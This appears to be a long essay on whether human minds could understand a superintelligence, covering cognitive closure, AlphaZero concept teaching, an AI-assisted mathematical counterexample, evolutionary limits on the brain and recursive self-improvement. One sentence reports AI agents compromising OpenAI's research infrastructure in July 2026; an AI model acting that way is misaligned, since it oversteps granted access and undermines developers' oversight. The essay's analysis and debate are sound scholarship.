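The linguist Noam Chomsky divides open questions into problems, which people may one day solve, and mysteries, which the human mind is not equipped to solve. Rats can learn complicated mazes, but he says they could never learn one that required turning right at every prime-numbered junction, because they cannot form the idea of a prime number. Chomsky thinks the same built-in structure that gives a mind its abilities also limits it. Children can learn a language from limited examples because their brains expect certain kinds of grammar, but those brains would struggle with a language whose grammar was very different. If people have a built-in talent for science, it presumably favours some theories and puts others out of reach.

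The philosopher Colin McGinn calls this cognitive closure. A mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never produce that theory. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn suggests that people are closed to the explanation of consciousness. People learn about experiences by introspection and about neurons by studying the brain, but neither method reveals both, and he doubts that people could use either to form the concept that connects them. He thinks the explanation is natural and that another kind of mind might find it easy. This answers Deutsch's comparison with the supernatural, since something can have an explanation even if one kind of mind could never grasp it.

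Deutsch's defenders can reply that rats don't explain anything, so their failure at the maze is weak evidence about a mind that does. People who meet an unfamiliar idea can invent a notation for it or build an instrument. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who compared smells that only dogs can detect with "thoughts we cannot think". But chemists can detect substances they can't smell, and physicists calculate with four-dimensional spaces they can't picture. The main dispute is whether notation can always extend thought the way instruments extend the senses.

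Differences between people pose a problem for Deutsch's claim of universality. Many adults never learn calculus despite years of lessons. He could say that they lacked time, interest or good teaching, but if that answer is always available, it is hard to see what would count as evidence against universality. If some of them really couldn't learn it, then some people fall below the boundary between minds that can understand everything and minds that can't, and even the ablest people could just as well fall below it.

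### One second of a machine's work, done by hand

Universality is about what people could do with unlimited time. Suppose that a machine performs 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations in a second, and that a person performs one operation per second without sleeping or making a mistake. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so the person would need

10¹⁵ ÷ (3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 32 million years

to repeat one second of the machine's work. At a more realistic pace of one operation a minute, it would take about 1.9 billion years. If the person wrote 40 results on each sheet of ordinary paper, the stack would be about 2.5 million kilometres high, more than six times the distance to the Moon. Eight billion people working at one operation per second could finish in about 35 hours, but only if they could divide the work perfectly.

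Yampolskiy proposes testing this by estimating how fast an average person can work through a learning task and asking whether 120 years, a very generous lifespan, would be enough to finish it. At one operation per second, a person would complete about 3.8 billion operations in that time. The machine in this example would do as many in four millionths of a second.

This rules out copying the machine's work, but understanding a calculation rarely requires repeating it. A pupil adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 could do it one addition at a time, or she could notice that 1 and 1,000,000 make 1,000,001, as do 2 and 999,999, and that there are 500,000 such pairs. Multiplying gives her 500,000,500,000, and she understands that total better than a pupil who did all the additions. People can also leave the tedious parts to a computer, as Deutsch expects them to. The 32 million years are a serious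 obstacle only when there is no shortcut, though some problems may be hard for every computer.

### Following every step

Even someone who had the 32 million years probably wouldn't understand the result. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook for answering written questions in Chinese. He knows no Chinese, but he matches symbols according to the rules and produces answers as good as a native speaker's. Some critics reply that the system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Even if they are right, the man himself doesn't, and universality is a claim about what people understand. Someone could likewise work through all of a superintelligence's reasoning about a new drug by hand without learning that it was about a drug.

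Computational universality can't establish that people could understand everything a superintelligence does. Understanding an argument involves knowing which steps matter, what would change if an assumption were different and where else the idea applies. This requires people to hold several parts of the argument in mind at once, and they can hold only a few. They get around this limit by grouping parts into larger units. A chess master, unlike a beginner, sees a castled king, its rook and three pawns as one unit.

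Grouping may let people grasp ideas of any size, but learning the groups takes time. Mathematics students study for years before they can read a research paper. Someone who lived for 80 years could not understand an idea that took 300 years of preparation, even if every lesson were easy.

### When a difference of degree acts like one of kind

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson knew the equations that govern the weather, and around the time of the First World War he used them to calculate a six-hour forecast by hand. It took him about six weeks, and the forecast was badly wrong. He later estimated that 64,000 people calculating together would be needed to keep pace with the world's weather. The difference between Richardson and a modern computer is one of degree, since both do the same kind of arithmetic, but it is large enough that only the computer can warn a town about tomorrow's storm.

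Accuracy can have the same effect. Someone who makes a mistake in one step out of 100 has about one chance in 23,000 of getting through 1,000 steps without a mistake. With an error rate of one step in 100,000, the chance is 99%. People can check their work, which improves their odds but takes more time. If a plan is long enough, a mind with a lower error rate can complete it when a more error-prone mind in practice cannot.

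Even if universality is true, the gap could therefore still be large. Universality would rule out one version of the strong claim, in which a superintelligence's thoughts are beyond human understanding in principle. But people might still understand those thoughts only eventually, and never soon enough for it to be useful.

### Whether human intelligence is general

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. One of them, Yann LeCun, said on a podcast that people think of themselves as general but that this is "simply an illusion", The Decoder reports in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said people are terrible at chess compared with machines, for example, because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible lines of play.

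Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but called brains and AI models approximate Turing machines, whose design could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found it more remarkable that people had invented chess than that they played it imperfectly.

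They were partly discussing different questions. LeCun was describing what brains do well with the memory they have, and Hassabis was describing what brains could learn without that limit. Hassabis's appeal to Turing also has a gap, because Turing's proof that one machine can run any program doesn't show that it can learn everything.

LeCun gave a better example in 2019, which Yampolskiy quotes. About a million nerve fibres carry signals from each eye to the brain. LeCun imagines a device that shuffles the fibres, so that the brain receives every point of the picture but in a fixed random arrangement. He is sure that the visual cortex would never learn to see normally, even if the device were there from infancy, because its connections are mostly local. If he is right about this thought experiment, part of the brain is specialised, but that doesn't refute Deutsch. A person with the device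 could record the signals, use a computer to find which fibres tend to be active together, and reconstruct the picture. She would then understand how the signals were arranged, even though she still couldn't see normally.

Yampolskiy argues that people test only for abilities they can recognise. Intelligence tests contain tasks that people can do, since setting others would be pointless, and the Turing test checks whether a machine can pass for a person. He compares this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because it is easier to see there. LeCun and several co-authors later made a similar point about blind spots, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*.

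If Yampolskiy is right, people can't show that their intelligence is general by doing well on every test they have thought of. But that doesn't show they are missing anything important. He gives examples of things machines can do and unaided people can't, such as working out a password from the sound of typing and telling from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes. Researchers easily recognised these abilities because they could compare the answers with the real passwords and the patients' records. An ability would be much harder to notice if nobody could check its results.

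### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Researchers can use chess to test whether people can learn from a superhuman mind. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from DeepMind's AlphaZero and teach them to some of the world's best players.

AlphaZero represents a chess position internally as thousands of numbers. The researchers compared the line of play it preferred with worse lines it had considered, and looked for patterns in the numbers that consistently separated them. They treated each pattern as a possible concept. They then trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a pattern, and checked whether its moves improved in new positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped patterns that already seemed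 to be present in human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it was the move AlphaZero would have played.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
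|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it somewhere else, to provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king. In one continuation, this let White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" after seeing it and explained why it worked.

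This is encouraging for Deutsch, though the experiment was small and had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The players also had trouble using what they had learned. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that after the training, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

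The experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers selected concepts that another program could learn easily. Many of the rejected patterns were probably familiar or useless, but some may have been valuable and hard to teach. The method also didn't put the concepts into words. The grandmasters learned from examples, and the researchers admit that their descriptions may not capture the concepts fully.

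### Mathematics that was hard to find and easy to check

In mathematics, people can sometimes confirm a machine's result long before they understand it. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, rules that turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. It says, roughly, that if such a map passes a standard test showing that it never sends two nearby points to the same place, then it never sends any two points to the same place. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that the AI model Claude Fable had helped to find:

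F(x, y, z) = ( (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy), y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The map passes the test because a quantity called its Jacobian determinant equals −2 everywhere. But it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to the point (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone can check by hand. Computer-checked versions appeared the same day, including one in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026).

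Finding the map was harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao points out that about 1,300 coefficients had to cancel to zero, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He thinks a brute-force search would very likely have failed.

Mathematicians soon worked out most of why the example works. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could have been the linear polynomial, so three different starting pairs give the same cubic. But if the starting pair changes only slightly, one can still tell which factor was which, so nearby pairs give different cubics. The last step is to show that a suitable collection of these pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can prove this by calculation, but he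 writes that he lacks "a completely satisfactory geometric explanation" of why it is true.

Tao had followed every step and still felt that he didn't fully understand one of them. Otherwise the case fits Deutsch's view well. People had failed to find the counterexample for decades, but they explained most of it within days of seeing it. Tao used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and check some of the calculations. However, the counterexample fits on a few lines, so it tested human understanding much less than a proof thousands of pages long would.

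### Solving and understanding

Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, discussed this difference in a declaration of 11 September 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, three days earlier. The medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and fear that mass-produced answers could stifle new ideas.

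Problem-solving is much easier to measure than understanding. *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise* (Goedecke, 2026) contrasts solving puzzles with inventing concepts. Others can recognise the answer to a puzzle, but mathematicians may need decades to find out whether a new concept was worthwhile. A list of solved problems therefore shows how far machines have surpassed people at solving problems, but it is much weaker evidence of whether people can understand the ideas.

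People also learn from problems they fail to solve. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 each time. If a machine had given him a proof, he would have had the answer but missed that discovery.

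Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will seem less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he argues that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, even though its proof runs to thousands of pages and no one mathematician can fully absorb it. Nguyen thinks it may likewise take many mathematicians working together to interpret what an AI system produces.

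Sharing the work would help people understand longer proofs, but machines can also produce more of them. *Mathematics and AI* (2026), an essay on a University of Oxford website, calls AI a threat to "the human infrastructure that we have built for understanding mathematics". In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 major problems. If ten mathematicians needed a year to interpret each solution, interpreting them all would take 3,720 person-years. People might be able to understand any one of a superintelligence's results but have time to study only a small share of them.

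## What evolution's way of working says about the human mind

People can hold only four or five items in mind at once, and they need years of study to learn a science. These limits are products of evolution, which several writers on AI regard as a slow and clumsy process that is unlikely to have produced the best possible mind. They take this as a sign that a mind could be much better. Whether they are right depends on how natural selection works and how far it had developed the human brain.

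### A search without foresight

Parents pass on their DNA with a few random copying errors, so their young differ slightly from them and from one another. Some of the young leave more offspring than others, partly because of those differences, and their versions of the DNA become more common in the next generation. Over many generations, natural selection amounts to a search through possible designs for ones that reproduce well.

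An engineer would find evolution a frustrating way to search for designs. Most random changes do nothing or do harm. Each design gets one test, which lasts a lifetime, and the only result is the number of offspring. Luck affects that number too, so an unusually clever ape that dies in a fall before breeding counts as a failure. A change can't spread on the basis of a benefit that will only appear a thousand generations later. Every intermediate form also has to survive, whereas an engineer can take an engine apart and leave it that way while working on it.

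*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) proposes asking, for any supposed improvement to the human body, why people have not already evolved it. If nobody can say, the improvement may well have a hidden drawback. But sometimes people lack an improvement because selection could not reach it by small steps. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) suggests the appendix as an example. Before surgery and antibiotics, people might have been better off without one, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection would have worked against every step towards losing it.

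A genome is at a local optimum when every small change would make it worse, even if some large change would make it better. How soon selection gets stuck at one depends on how much genes affect one another. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) describes two extreme cases in a standard mathematical model, using a genome of 5 million letters. If each letter affects fitness independently of the rest, selection always finds the best genome, after changing about three quarters of a random starting sequence. If the effect of every letter depends on all the others, selection stops after about 17 changes.

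After those 17 changes, nearly all of the 5 million letters would still be random, but altering any one of them would do harm, so a biologist might wrongly conclude that selection had chosen them all. Real genomes lie between the two extremes, but the model shows that a brain could be far from the best possible even if it were easy to damage and hard to improve by small steps.

### How fast a trait can change

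Animal breeders predict the effect of selection with a short formula, the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

S, the selection differential, is the difference between the average value of a trait among the animals that become parents and its average in their whole generation. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that parents reliably pass on to their young. R is the resulting change in the average from one generation to the next.

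Suppose human brain weight has a standard deviation of 130 grams and a heritability of 0.5. If a breeder allowed only the heavier-brained half of the population to have children, the parents' brains would be about 104 grams heavier than average, and the next generation's would be 52 grams heavier. At that rate, brains would gain a kilogram, roughly the difference between a chimpanzee's and a person's, in about 20 generations. In practice they probably wouldn't, because useful variation would start to run out and mothers would have great trouble giving birth.

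Natural selection was far weaker. Bostrom and colleagues cite a selection differential of 0.0004 per generation for human brain weight during the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. They don't state the unit. If it is the standard deviation, as is usual, the parents' brains were about a twentieth of a gram heavier than their generation's average, and the next generation's average rose by a fortieth of a gram. At that rate, adding a kilogram would take about 40,000 generations, or roughly a million years.

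There was time for that, since the ancestors of people and chimpanzees parted perhaps six or seven million years ago, or about 220,000 generations of 30 years. A rough count of mutations gives a similar number of generations. According to *Evolution explains the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes* (2025), each lineage has accumulated about 22 million mutations since the split, at about 100 per generation.

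The breeder in the example selects 2,000 times as strongly as nature did. Human brains therefore seem to have grown slowly because larger ones gave little net reproductive advantage, not because brain tissue couldn't change faster.

The equation describes selection among variants that are already common, but new variants take a long time to become common. By Bostrom and colleagues' figures, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% needs 9,200 generations, or about a quarter of a million years, to spread from one copy in 10,000 to half of all copies. At that rate, only about 24 such mutations could have spread one after another since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. But many can spread at the same time, and biologists disagree about how many.

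### How much selection can do in one generation

In 1957, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane made an early estimate of how fast natural selection can replace old gene variants with new ones. For a new variant to replace an old one, carriers of the old one must die young or have fewer children. Haldane calculated that these early deaths and missing births typically add up to about 30 times the size of the population over the course of the replacement. If selection can remove a tenth of the population per generation, a species can complete one replacement every 300 generations. That would allow only about 730 replacements since the split with chimpanzees. The limit is not firm, though, because a single early death can remove several inferior variants at once.

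Robert Worden measured the same process in bits. In a 1995 paper, which he revisits and defends in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022), he counted the information that shows up in bodies and behaviour. If half a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection makes all the eyes blue, the species has gained one bit. He concluded that, over the long term, a species can gain at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, where N is the average number of offspring per couple. With four offspring, of which two survive to breed, the limit is one bit. All the species' traits share that limit, so the brain gets only part of it.

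At one bit per generation, the human line could have gained at most 220,000 bits since it split from the chimpanzee line. That is about 27 kilobytes, or as much text as a long magazine article.

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. He treated a genome as a string of G bits, each either good or bad, and defined fitness as the number of good bits. Individuals then differ in fitness by on the order of √G. If the less fit half die before breeding, average fitness rises by about that much, and sexual reproduction reshuffles the survivors' genes so that the next generation can make a similar gain. For a genome of 100 million bits, Worden's figure for people, the gain is up to 10,000 bits per generation. Without sexual reproduction, the gain in MacKay's model is about one bit per generation.

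Worden objects that the benefits of good genes don't simply add up. Cells run on chains of chemical reactions, and if one enzyme in a chain fails, having good versions of the others doesn't help. MacKay objects that Worden's model makes an animal's chance of having young depend only on its own genes and ignores competition. Worden thinks this simplification makes little difference, though he accepts that his proof was not rigorous.

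The dispute is partly about what each man was counting, but it also reflects the two extremes that Peck and Waxman describe. Selection can improve thousands of genes at once if they act independently, but very few if they all depend on one another. There is evidence that MacKay's assumption is sometimes reasonable. In a discussion below *SRG 4*, another set of notes from the reading group on Bostrom's book, a participant says that adding up the effects of separate genes accounts for most of the inherited variation in traits such as intelligence. But this describes small differences between brains that already work. A new kind of brain circuit needs many parts to fit together, so Worden's slower rate may be closer to the truth in that case.

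Worden infers that the human brain has gained very little new design in the past 2 million years compared with what other mammals' brains already contained. If so, selection has barely begun to refine whatever is new in people, and easy improvements may remain. But selection has had far longer to refine the rest of the design, which may therefore be much harder to improve.

### What a larger or faster brain would have cost

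The brain makes up about 2% of a person's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, and about 60% in newborns. Bostrom and colleagues point out that food was often scarce for early humans, so a brain that used more energy could easily do more harm than good. A baby's head also has to fit through the birth canal, which can't widen much without making it harder to walk upright. Children could have done more of their growing after birth, but a longer childhood was dangerous. These limits matter less for well-fed people who can have Caesarean sections, and the birth canal doesn't limit the size of a machine.

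Natural selection also could not use some materials. Bacteria can make microscopic metal crystals, but no animal has grown a wire or a silicon chip. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes a passage from *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom compares nerve cells with electronics.

| | Human brain | Electronic hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second of each element | About 200 at most | About 2 billion |
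| Speed of signals | Up to 120 metres per second | Up to 300 million metres per second |
| Number of elements | Just under 100 billion neurons | Whatever the builders can house and power |
| Working memory | Four or five items | Can be much larger |
| Wear | Tires in hours and decays over decades | Does neither |

Slow neurons limit how a brain can work. Bostrom estimates that anything it does in under a second can involve no more than about a hundred consecutive steps, so it has to do many things at once. This suits recognising a face much better than long division. Slow signals also limit the brain's size. For a signal to cross a brain and return within a hundredth of a second, the brain must be no more than about 60 centimetres across. An electronic system could be as big as a dwarf planet and meet the same condition.

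### The minimum needed for civilization

Bostrom's argument about where people stand can be set out as follows:

1. Selection favoured reproduction, and favoured intelligence only where it helped with that.
2. The costs of energy and birth, and the slowness of nerve cells, held intelligence back.
3. People built a civilization soon after they became able to.
4. Therefore human intelligence is probably nearer the minimum needed for civilization than the maximum possible.

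The first premise is compatible with selection for intelligence. Brains roughly tripled in size in the human line despite their drawbacks, so something about them must have helped our ancestors survive or reproduce. But Bostrom and colleagues note that there has been little specific selection for reading or formal mathematics, and they think fairly minor changes to the brain might greatly improve both, perhaps while weakening smell or navigation.

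"Soon" in the third premise needs qualifying. Human skulls from 300,000 years ago held brains about as large as today's, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. That delay lasted around 10,000 generations, though it is less than 5% of the time since the split with chimpanzees. Farming then started independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years, as the climate grew warmer and steadier. This suggests that people had been clever enough for some time but had lacked the right conditions or enough accumulated culture. If so, they were already somewhat above the minimum when they began to farm, though perhaps not far above it.

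The delay is also hard to reconcile with Bostrom's picture of a quantity that was still rising when it crossed a threshold, because brain size seems to have levelled off well before civilization began. Selection may have gone as far as it could, but what stopped it need not have been a limit on intelligence. Selection stops favouring larger brains when further growth would, on balance, reduce the number of surviving children. For early humans, that could have happened long before extra brain stopped being useful for thinking.

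### Where selection did reach a limit

A slow and blind process can still produce a nearly perfect result. A light-detecting cell in the human eye can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. Selection doesn't always need very long, either. *A misguided article on why the theory of evolution is obsolete* describes Nilsson and Pelger's 1994 model, in which a light-sensitive spot becomes an eye with a lens in a few hundred thousand years.

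Natural selection was unusually well suited to improving eyes. Slightly sharper sight is slightly more useful at every stage, so no intermediate form was worse than the one before. Animals have also needed to see for more than 500 million years, while none of our ancestors had a comparable need to do physics.

Even the eye has a serious flaw. In people and other vertebrates, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-detecting cells and leave through a hole in the retina, which causes a blind spot. An octopus's fibres run behind the cells, so it has no blind spot. Turning the vertebrate retina round would require a large change, and the intermediate steps would probably make an animal's sight worse. The vertebrate eye is therefore at a physical limit in one respect but only at a local optimum in another, so the perfection of one part of an organ is weak evidence that evolution perfected the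 whole.

Evolution also made up for its crude method with an immense number of trials. According to a PsyPost explainer on superintelligence, simulating the evolution of nervous systems within a year would take about 10³⁹ calculations per second, far more than any existing computer can perform. After a search that large, one might expect the result to be hard to beat.

But most of those trials involved creatures such as worms and insects, whose brains were not evolving into anything like ours. Only about 100 billion people have ever lived, and selection acted on many of their traits besides intelligence, including resistance to disease. PsyPost similarly argues that evolution was a wasteful way to look for intelligence because it didn't select only for that. So even an immense search could have left the possibilities for higher intelligence almost unexplored.

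### Whether the brain is already as efficient as physics allows

The AI writer Jacob Cannell disputes that slow nerve cells are a handicap. In *Brain Efficiency*, he argues that the brain uses at most about ten times the minimum energy a device of its size and kind would need for the same work.

Cannell starts from the minimum energy that physics requires for erasing a bit of information. Reliable computing needs more than this, because at that level random heat would constantly flip the bits. He estimates that the junctions between nerve cells multiply signals to a precision of up to about 8 bits, and that each multiplication takes many thousands of charged particles. He adds the energy lost as signals travel along the brain's wiring. The total comes to a watt or two, while the brain uses about 10 watts for computing. By his estimate, a 2021 graphics chip with about the same computing power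 used 30 times as much.

On this view, the brain's slowness is a sensible use of limited energy. The energy a brain uses rises with its speed, so the same number of watts can run a small memory fast or a huge one slowly. Cannell thinks the huge, slow memory is better for a creature that has to learn from a lifetime of experience. By his figures, a brain-like device running a thousand times faster than a brain would need about 10 kilowatts. One running a million times faster would need 10 megawatts, and if it were the size of a brain, it would be hotter than the surface of the Sun.

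*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply by a writer who posts as DaemonicSigil, argues that Cannell confuses what physics forbids with what engineers find impractical. Physics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit from one place to another. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. Multiplication also doesn't have to work the way the brain does it. DaemonicSigil calculates that the theoretical minimum energy for a digital multiplication of the same precision is more than 18,000 times lower than Cannell's estimate.

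Cannell answered that he was writing about conventional computers, which turn the energy of each bit into heat, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. He doubts that anyone will soon build computers that avoid this. His claim is therefore about foreseeable engineering, and it may be right, but it doesn't set a limit on every possible mind.

The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy published its conversations with two physicists who also think the brain is far from the theoretical minimum. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert says this about the complicated machinery that carries a signal along a nerve fibre, though he adds that some other biological processes, such as building proteins, are very efficient. Jess Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computing is anywhere near the minimum, according to *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*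 (2020).

Even if Cannell is right about foreseeable machines, his conclusion would make a superhuman mind more expensive but wouldn't rule it out. Efficiency is the amount of work done per watt, and a machine can use far more watts than a person. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts uses as much power as ten million brains. Cannell's thousandfold speed-up requires only 10 kilowatts, about what a large electric shower uses. Engineers would have to spread the machine out to cool it, and its signals would then have further to travel, but neither problem obviously keeps machines close to the human level.

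Cannell also leaves software out of the essay. A brain might perform each operation very efficiently and still need far too many of them. Yudkowsky points out in his essay on Read the Sequences that people need their full concentration, and trillions of connections between nerve cells, to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. A pocket calculator does it with a few thousand transistors. In a comment under DaemonicSigil's reply, Cannell says he thinks the brain's software is reasonably efficient too, but admits that his case for this is "softer and less quantitative".

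### Learning within a lifetime

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects the comparison between evolution and AI development altogether. He is arguing against the forecast that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable while the methods for keeping them safe stop working. People who make this forecast often point out that evolution improved our ancestors slowly for millions of years, and then people went from stone tools to spacecraft with hardly any further change to the brain.

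Pope answers that evolution shaped a process of learning, and each person's brain then used that process to learn things evolution never taught, such as how to make spacecraft. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each brain makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in the time evolution makes one. For most of history, nearly all of what a person learned was lost when they died. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of it, knowledge could accumulate about 100,000 times faster than it had through evolution.

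AI developers put most of their computing power into training a single large model, and they keep what it has learned. They don't delete the result after billions of steps of learning, make one small change to the design and start again, as evolution does. Training is therefore better compared to a person's education, and Pope sees no store of wasted learning in AI that could suddenly become available, as it did for people.

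This is a good objection to one common argument from evolution, which holds that because evolution took millions of years to produce human intelligence by blind trial and error, engineers who know what they want should surpass it almost at once. Engineers have their own method, with its own obstacles, rather than a faster version of evolution's search. The best evidence about how fast their method works is the record of AI itself.

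Pope's objection does not undermine the claim that intelligence can exceed the human level, because that claim is about where evolution stopped, not how quickly something else could go further. His account also gives another reason to believe it. If people owe their abilities to learning, those abilities depend on how well a brain learns, how much experience it gets and how long it lasts. At Pope's rate, a person who lives to 80 makes about 5 billion adjustments in all, and learning ends there only because the body wears out.

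But Pope goes too far in concluding that AI forecasters can learn nothing from evolution. If brains had tripled in size and their owners had gained no new abilities, that would have been a reason to expect less from larger AI models. Since people did gain a great deal, the growth in brain size should count as at least a little evidence for expecting more from larger models.

### Why the argument gives no size

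The argument from evolution gives good support to the modest claim that the human level is not a natural stopping place for intelligence. Natural selection mostly favored traits other than intelligence, and it worked under constraints that machines don't share, with materials that engineers have already improved on. Hsu's calculation about genetic engineering suggests that greater intelligence than ours may be possible even with the same materials.

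Bostrom concludes that people are nearer the minimum intelligence needed for civilization than the maximum, but the evidence helps estimate only the distance to the minimum. The short time between the first modern human brains and the first cities suggests that this distance is small. The constraints on evolution suggest that the maximum is above human intelligence, but not how far above. If it were only slightly higher, people could be close to both.

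We can't work out how far a superintelligence could outstrip people by adding up the constraints on the human brain, because we don't know how much intelligence faster parts or a larger brain would add. Among people, brain size correlates only moderately with mental ability, at about 0.4, and a sperm whale's brain is five times the size of a person's.

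## Whether a system that improves itself escapes evolution's limits

Evolution produced human intelligence, but that intelligence did not improve how evolution works. Mutation and selection worked on early humans in the same way as on worms, and a cleverer ape did not get better mutations. Evolution's method did change over time, for example when sexual reproduction evolved, which makes selection far faster in MacKay's model, but no brain planned that change. An AI company, by contrast, can use its newest model to work on the methods for training the next one.

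Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. In practice, a model writes code and runs experiments for a successor instead of rewriting itself, and people still decide what to train.

### What AI research does differently

Mutations are random, but researchers choose what to change. If a model loses track of the beginning of a long document, they can look for a design that would fix the problem. Many of their ideas fail, but they have a reason for trying each one.

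Engineers can look inside a system they are improving, which natural selection could not do. They can stop a training run, find the faulty part and replace it. This has limits, because the billions of numbers that training produces are much harder to read than the code that trains the model.

A child inherits its parents' genes but not their knowledge of chemistry. A company, however, can copy everything a model has learned and train the copy further, or use the model's answers to train its successor.

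A half-finished model doesn't have to find food or escape predators. Developers can accept months of bad results on the way to a better design, as long as their funding lasts.

AI models still come in generations, though. Testing a new basic design usually requires a new training run, and a large run can occupy thousands of chips for months. Small experiments are cheaper, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a chain of work, including designing an improvement, building the software to test it at scale, catching bugs and adding the ideas that work to a main training run. A failure at any step can delay the rest. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. A smarter model might find a cheaper way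 to train its successor, but thinking faster would not by itself shorten a training run.

### From Good's argument to Chalmers's premises

Good expected his ultraintelligent machine to design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But each improvement could be smaller than the one before, so his conclusion also needs an assumption about the size of the improvements.

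Chalmers's 2010 paper makes that assumption explicit. He calls a system at or above the human level AI, one more intelligent than any person AI+, and one at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse AI++. In outline, he argues:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore there will be AI++.

Each premise assumes that nothing, such as a war or a decision to stop, prevents the step. To defend the third premise, Chalmers imagines a chain of systems. The first AI+ exceeds its designer's intelligence by some amount, and each system then designs a successor that exceeds its own by at least the same amount. After enough steps, the chain reaches AI++.

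The chain of self-improvement depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also describes how the thesis could fail, with a 10% gain leading to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if that series continued forever, the total gain would be only about 21%.

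Chalmers supports the thesis by pointing out that a fairly small difference in ability between Turing and an average person led to a very large difference in what they designed. This is weak evidence that the thesis holds across a long series of self-improvements. Turing could build on other mathematicians' work, and most people have never tried to design a computer. Even if the thesis holds around the human level, it could fail ten steps further up.

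Chalmers's argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity, which some people deny it is. The argument works with any ability that helps a system create other systems with more of it, provided that improving that ability also tends to improve others people care about. Skill at AI research is an obvious candidate.

### How speed depends on r

A simple model shows how much depends on proportionality. Let A be a system's ability at AI research, and suppose that

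rate of improvement = k × Aʳ

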